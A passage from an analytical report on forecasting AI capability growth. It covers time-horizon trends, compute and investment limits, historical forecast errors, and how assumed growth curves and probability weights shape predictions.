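J = (C‴ · C) / (C′ · C″)

This measure equals 1 for any exponential, ⅓ for t³ and 3 for the hyperbola 1/(T − t), so values above 1 would be evidence of super-exponential growth. But estimating a third derivative takes a long run of precise data. Orban tested a detector only on simulated data, where it found 85% to 95% of the jolts and raised false alarms in 5% to 15% of cases. Orban says a test on real data is still to come.

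### Readings to late 2026

The capability indices have not shown the plateau that the two-component model predicted for the second half of 2026. Epoch AI's public index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a November report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By Epoch's rule, OpenAI's rate corresponds to a time horizon that doubles every 3.7 months, compared with 4.3 months for the public index. Because the two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, the difference is too small to show an acceleration.

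Anthropic's models give the strongest evidence of a further speed-up. As The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports, METR spent 11 weeks investigating the company. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the speed-up as of October 2026 to AI's help with research. In September, Anthropic itself had reported no sustained doubling of its pace.

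Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could argue from public models alone that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and the pace was otherwise unchanged, but that reading is untenable once the internal models are included.

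Naam gives two other explanations in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The first is that Anthropic started behind the leading companies, and catching up is easier than leading. The second is faster growth in spending and other inputs, which the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found seems to explain much of the acceleration. Catching up would explain the contrast between Anthropic's doubled pace and the nearly steady public index, but so could unreleased models.

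If the doubled pace is real, the horizon is still growing exponentially but with a shorter doubling time, because the index is still following a straight line, only a steeper one. Growth becomes super-exponential only if the slope keeps rising.

### Progress on real work

Naam mainly argues that the benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. From company data, he calculates that AI completes 80% of real research tasks that are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. Extrapolations from the capability indices give task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also finds that the task length for OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those extrapolations predict.

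The first finding concerns the horizon's level and doesn't change the doubling time, provided the horizon is always overstated by the same factor of 33. The second concerns the trend, but other OpenAI figures from the same release suggest the opposite. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

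METR's formula can roughly convert OpenAI's gains into doublings of the time horizon. With the β of 0.86 from the first section, each doubling multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, so the gains amount to about 1.8 doublings on the shorter tasks and 2.2 on the longer ones. If the gains took about seven months, the horizon doubled every three to four months, about as fast as on the benchmarks. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. The true gain was larger than measured if staff moved on to harder tasks, and smaller if they learned to pick tasks that suit agents.

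### Which curves remain possible?

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to METR's results on individual tasks, allowing tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. All four described the past about equally well. The table gives the average forecast for when the 50% time horizon will reach one month and 125 years, with the 95% range in brackets.

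| Growth of the time horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Faster, with a power-law curve | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Faster, with a quadratic curve | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
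| Levels off at a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss thinks even these ranges are too narrow, because he treated the human completion times as exact. He also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity, a date at which the curve goes to infinity. His estimate of that date stayed where his starting assumptions had put it, so the data contained no information about the date.

In a reply to the post, a METR researcher suggested that the exponential or a slightly faster curve would fit best if the data included models going back to 2019. Moss then added them and found that the four curves still fitted about equally well, although all fitted poorly around a visible bend in 2024.

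Another reanalysis shows that a bend in the trend could also come from the tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time a task takes people. Difficulty does rise steadily over most of the range, but tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

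Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted the models' estimated ability instead of their horizons, the points fell almost exactly on METR's original ones after rescaling. But they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising with task length in the same way for longer tasks. If difficulty rose steeply between one-week and one-month tasks, horizons would seem to stall even though models were improving as fast as before, and if it hardly rose, they would seem to accelerate.

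The further away the ceiling is, the longer it would take for better data to settle the question. Suppose the leading horizon is 16 hours and doubling roughly every four months, and the ceiling is 160 hours. The horizon would reach half the ceiling in about 13 months. Only then would its shortfall below an exponential be as large as METR's usual error. With a ceiling of 1,600 hours, this would take more than two years. Even with the lower ceiling, evaluators would by then need tasks that take a person about 80 hours, and the longest in the TH1.1 suite take about 30.

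## How should a forecaster allow for a boom that ends?

New measurements may take more than a year to reveal a ceiling, and companies and governments have to plan before then. A forecaster can estimate the chance of a slowdown from the trend's age, from the record of past technologies, or from how long chips, money and other inputs can keep growing. Estimates based on the trend's age put the chance of a change within two years anywhere from 13% to 50%, depending on when the trend began. Evidence about inputs is more informative, and it suggests that compute can keep growing fast until about 2027 or 2028 and will then probably slow. Progress would then continue, but with a longer doubling time.

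### What a trend's age implies

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests that people who don't trust anyone's account of what drives a trend should, by default, expect it to last about as long again as it already has. He calls this rule Lindy's law and illustrates it with a geyser. An eruption in the next hour is quite likely if the geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, but very unlikely if it last erupted 100,000 years ago, because a passer-by would have to arrive at the very end of the cycle by chance.

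The rule follows from assuming that we come across a trend at a random moment in its life. Suppose it has lasted a years so far and will last T years in total. The fraction a/T is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next x years if T is less than a + x, which means that a/T is greater than a/(a + x). The probability of this is:

P = 1 − a/(a + x) = x/(a + x)

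Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%, and the median time remaining is seven years. He also calls seven years the average, but this formula gives an infinite average because a few trends last extremely long.

The result depends heavily on the starting date. The table adds two other dates that a forecaster could defend.

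| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Ends within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks succeed at image recognition, 2012 | 14 years | 7% | 13% | 26% |
| METR's first data point, 2019 | 7 years | 13% | 22% | 42% |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 33% | 50% | 71% |

The 22% and the 50% can both be reasonable because they concern different trends. The time horizon has doubled about every four months since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. If trends could end only by slowing, the formula would give a 50% chance that the four-month pace lasts another two years, a 28% chance that growth slows but stays at or above the seven-month pace, and a 22% chance that it falls below the seven-month pace.

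But a trend can also end by speeding up, as the slower one did in 2024. The formula gives the chance of a change in either direction, so Alexander's 22% isn't the probability of a plateau.

The argument is valid only if the moment of observation is random and the forecaster knows nothing else that matters. Neither condition quite holds for AI. People tend to notice a boom once it has become dramatic. That may be late in the boom, in which case the formula understates the chance that it ends soon. Forecasters also know a good deal about chip production and investment. Alexander accepts that understanding the process is better, and offers the rule for cases of real ignorance. The rule is most useful as a check on overconfidence. Someone who puts the chance of a change within two years at 2% or 95% should be able to point to specific evidence.

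### How well did past trends continue?

Cost records for other technologies show how far a straight line on a logarithmic chart usually misses. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) took the records of 53 technologies and, for each past year, forecast later costs from the trend up to that year. This produced more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

They treated progress as a random walk with a steady drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then each year:

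y_(t+1) = y_t + μ + shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, and K is the typical size of the shocks. A shock permanently moves the cost to a new level, so errors accumulate. If the forecaster estimates μ from m past changes, and K is known, the expected squared error after τ years is:

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. The second is larger when τ exceeds m. With seven years of data, most of the expected error in a two-year forecast therefore comes from new shocks, while most of it in a 20-year forecast comes from misjudging the trend.

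The table shows the typical error the formula gives for a trend with seven years of data, as a factor in either direction. It uses Farmer and Lafond's estimates of K for transistors and for DNA sequencing.

| Years ahead | K = 0.24 (transistors) | K = 0.83 (DNA sequencing) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3× | 2.4× |
| 2 | 1.5× | 3.8× |
| 5 | 2.0× | 11× |
| 10 | 3.3× | 60× |

The squared errors in the real forecasts were about twice as large as this simple version predicts, because good and bad years each tended to come in runs.

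Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. DNA sequencing was the fastest in the collection. Its cost fell by about 57% a year, a 2.3-fold annual improvement. METR's time horizon has grown more than threefold a year, so the right-hand column is probably the better guide, though a time horizon is not a cost. By that column's figures, a two-year forecast that was four times too high or too low would not be unusual.

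Farmer and Lafond found that trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. More than 11 years ahead, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though they had much less data at that range. However, they had dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because these showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record. One was nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the middle of a boom can't drop the technologies that will later disappoint, so the errors above are probably too small to use for a boom.

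Compute for AI has also grown unusually fast. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* compared the fourfold yearly growth in AI compute with the fastest growth periods of other technologies. Mobile phone adoption doubled each year from 1980 to 1987, solar capacity grew 1.5-fold a year from 2001 to 2010, and genome sequencing 3.3-fold a year from 2008 to 2015. These periods lasted seven to nine years. Epoch AI picked them for their peak growth, so they don't show how long a boom normally lasts, but none is a precedent for decades of growth at this speed.

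### Experts have missed in both directions

Forecasters have often expected a slowdown too early. Astral Codex Ten shows that the International Energy Agency repeatedly projected in its *World Energy Outlook* that yearly solar installations would level off, but they kept growing. The United Nations made a similar mistake with falling birth rates in several countries, predicting again and again that the decline was about to slow.

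Airspeed records rose through three or four generations of engines, from propellers to ramjets, and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. According to Alexander, ramjets had reached their limit and nobody had enough economic reason to develop a successor. A forecaster who expected each S-curve to be followed by another would have been wrong from then on. Forecasts of American nuclear costs were also too optimistic, by a factor of about three over several decades, according to Farmer and Lafond.

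These cases are famous because the forecasts failed, so they can't show which mistake is more common. They do suggest looking at what limits growth. An engineer who knew the limits of ramjets and an economist who knew what governments would pay for could have predicted the end of the airspeed records without fitting a curve. For AI, a forecaster would need to know about chips, money, power and data.

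### How long can compute keep growing?

In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concluded that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could all continue on trend until 2030. It said the most likely causes of a departure from trend were a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research, which would speed up growth.

The figures to November 2026 show rapid growth at the leading companies and slower growth in the total supply of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, while quarterly chip sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in chip sales is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips.

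Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five.

Once they run out of room, capital spending would have to more than double every year to keep up fourfold growth, even with better chips. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to rise to more than $8 trillion in 2030, or close to 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. It doesn't expect progress to stop suddenly, because even constant spending would keep adding chips for years.

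Money may become tight before then. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies can cover the gap by borrowing or using reserves, but if they borrow, how long the boom lasts depends partly on their lenders.

Larger projects also take longer to build. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated how long a developer has to wait at each level of investment.

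| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

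Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the wait for investors who want to see returns before they pay for the next step. Epoch AI calculated that these longer waits would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035, though it said the effect could be smaller.

The slowdown had not appeared in OpenAI's spending by 2026. The 2025 estimate assumed that its compute stock was growing 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. This counts against an early slowdown, but it is little evidence about chip factories, because developers can't build those faster by spending more this year.

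Electricity and text also limit scaling. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* expected power to run short first and chip manufacturing second, but still thought that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be possible by 2030. That would be about as big a jump from the models of 2024 as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that natural text will run out at around the same time as the money, and that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. It would then take another 20 to 25 years to repeat the scaling of the roughly six years after ChatGPT.

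### What would slower compute do to time horizons?

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate when AI would reach given time horizons under a slowdown of this kind. They treat the ratio between the growth rates of compute and the time horizon as constant because they assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute.

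OpenAI's projections, as reported in September 2025, implied that its compute would grow at about the past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. On that path, the 50% time horizon reaches one month in 2033, whereas the old trend implied 2029. The 80% horizon reaches one month seven years later than the old trend implied.

To test the model, the researchers compared Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, since each family uses much the same algorithms. The time horizon rose roughly as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.45, over about four orders of magnitude. But most of the time horizons were estimates from other benchmarks, and the returns seemed to diminish slightly for the largest models. When the researchers allowed for these diminishing returns, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. Counting human researchers as an input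 made little difference, since halving compute growth still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%.

Progress in 2026 has overtaken some of these dates. Claude Mythos Preview reached a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring. From there, the horizon would reach a month in about 14 months at the recent pace, or two years at the old one. Both dates fall by about spring 2028, before most of the expected slowdown, so the slowdown would mainly delay longer tasks and more reliable work.

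In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, Ord also predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning might be possible beyond the one he had already expected, and a batch of new data centres was about to open. He added that time horizons might keep rising partly because METR's test takes little account of how much a model costs to run.

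*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that progress would stay fast even if investment stopped rising as a share of the economy. Better algorithms multiply effective compute by about three each year and better hardware by about 1.4, for a combined tenfold increase every 1.6 years. If the time horizon grows as effective compute to the power of 0.45, the exponent from the Llama and Qwen models, it would double about every 13 months.

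The reply assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate without faster growth in compute for experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume the opposite. In their OpenAI data, compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. If compute grew only because hardware improved, both would grow 1.4-fold a year, and the horizon would double about every two years. So if spending levels off, the doubling time could be between one and two years, depending on how much AI research needs additional compute. The doubling time could be shorter if AI systems took over the research and found improvements without more experiments, which Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model excludes.

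### Physical ceilings are much further away

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimated how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) effective compute could still grow.

| Source of growth | Room left | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 13 | Learning far more efficiently than a human brain |
| Chip technology | about 6 | The minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit |
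| Chip production on Earth | about 5 | Solar power and a larger share of electricity |
| Chip production in space | about 9 more | All the energy the sun emits |

For software, they estimated that a person learns from about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime, while a future GPT-6 might need 10²⁹. That leaves five orders of magnitude before a model learns as efficiently as a person. They added 4 to 12 more because brains evolved under biological constraints and people spend little of their lives in focused study, which gives a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13. For chips, physical limits allow about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with 10¹³ today, though current chip designs can probably improve only about 200-fold.

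Davidson and colleagues call this a rough research note, and each estimate could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Even so, the estimated limits on Earth leave room for effective compute to grow by about 24 orders of magnitude in total. If it grew 15-fold a year, from fivefold growth in training compute and a threefold gain in efficiency, it would take about 20 years to reach those limits. Physical limits therefore give almost no reason to expect a plateau by 2028. Costs, construction times and regulation could stop growth long before it reaches them.

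### How the assumed curve drives a forecast

Published dates for advanced AI often depend more on the assumed shape of growth than on the data. The forecast for the AI 2027 scenario, for example, started with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to exponential growth and about 40% to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

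On the second curve, the doublings take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months wherever it started. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach the two horizons that the forecasters thought a "superhuman coder" might need. The figures are based on 2,000 working hours a year and leave out any further speed-up from AI doing research, which the forecasters' model added to both curves.

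| Growth of the time horizon | To 1.5 months of work | To 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling 10% faster | 29 months | 37 months |

The required horizons differ by a factor of 80. That difference moves the date by more than two years with exponential growth, but by only eight months on the faster curve. When one reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date was still in 2026, although its median moved to 2035.

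A computational physicist who examined the model objected that the forecasters had given little reason for choosing this curve and had assumed, without allowing for uncertainty, that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The forecasters had argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. That is plausible for people, but the opposite could be true for AI, because there are far fewer worked examples of very long projects to learn from than of short ones. Even if the forecasters were right, we couldn't tell from their argument whether each doubling should take 10% less time or 2% less. A later version of the model included uncertainty in this figure.

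The group behind the scenario, the AI Futures Project, now forecasts an "automated coder". Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the next update moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. The forecast still depends heavily on the assumption about growth. When a reader of the December 2025 version made the time horizon grow exponentially with effective compute, the automated coder didn't arrive until 2042.

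That model does allow for the boom to fade. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said its forecast has a long tail of late dates partly because compute and the number of researchers grow more slowly later on. If AI doesn't automate coding before those inputs slow down, the wait could be much longer, which a single median date doesn't show.

### A forecast with several outcomes

The following illustration covers the next two years. The probabilities are examples, not estimates from data:

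- 60% that the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, which multiplies it by 64
- 30% that it doubles once a year, which multiplies it by 4
- 10% that it stays where it is

The middle case is roughly what we would expect if spending levelled off and algorithms kept improving. The median outcome is 64×, because more than half of the probability is on the fast path. The mean is 0.6 × 64 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 1, or about 40×. The geometric mean, which averages the number of doublings, is 2^(0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 2), or about 18×.

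Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, the three outcomes are about six months of work, a week and a half, and two days. The mean is nearly four months and the geometric mean is less than two months, but the forecaster expects neither outcome.

Small shifts in the weights can also change these summaries a lot. The second row below moves 11 percentage points from the fast path to yearly doublings. The third instead moves 10 points to the previous section's accelerating path, which gives a 415-fold increase in two years.

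| Four-month doublings | Yearly doublings | Plateau | Accelerating | Median | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 64× | 40× | 18× |
| 49% | 41% | 10% | 0% | 4× | 33× | 14× |
| 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 64× | 75× | 22× |

The median falls from 64× to 4× when the probability of the fast path drops just below 50%, and the mean nearly doubles when acceleration is given a small probability. A forecaster should therefore report the whole distribution, so that readers can find the figures they need for their decisions, such as the 60% chance in the first row that AI will be able to complete month-long tasks.

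The real distribution would also include outcomes between these. For example, if the fast pace lasted one more year and the horizon then doubled every year, it would grow 16-fold.

### What should change the weights?

New capability scores should change them quickly. By Epoch AI's rule of five index points per doubling, four-month doublings add 7.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index in six months, yearly doublings add 2.5, and a plateau adds none. Suppose the measured gain has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Bayes' rule, which multiplies each starting probability by how well that outcome predicted the result, then gives:

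| Measured gain in six months | Four-month doublings | Yearly doublings | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 7.5 points | 94% | 6% | under 1% |
| 5 points | 65% | 33% | 2% |
| 2.5 points | 18% | 68% | 14% |

This calculation treats the pace as fixed for the whole two years. In reality a boom can run at full speed until shortly before it ends, so a gain of 7.5 points shows that the fast pace has lasted until now, and doesn't justify 94% confidence in the next two years. For that, a forecaster needs to watch the inputs:

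- **Chip sales.** If the growth of quarterly sales stayed well below 2.5-fold a year after Nvidia's new chips had reached customers, yearly doublings would become more likely.
- **Finance.** Cuts in capital spending would point the same way, especially if lenders became reluctant once spending exceeded the companies' cash flow. Continued fast growth in AI revenue would be evidence for the fast path.
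- **The leading companies' share of compute.** The closer OpenAI and Anthropic get to using most of the world's supply, the sooner their growth has to fall to the industry's rate.
- **Reinforcement learning.** If the index kept rising by 14 points a year well after this stage of training had caught up with pretraining in compute, Ord's forecast would look too pessimistic.
- **AI's help with research.** Reliable measurements above Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, a 15% rise in research productivity per index point, would justify more weight on acceleration.
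- **Deliberate pauses.** If every leading developer stopped for three months and then resumed at the old pace, the time horizon would end up about 40% below its previous path, with the same doubling time as before. A pause by one company would matter less, because others could still advance the frontier. A lasting limit on training compute would be more like a permanent slowdown.
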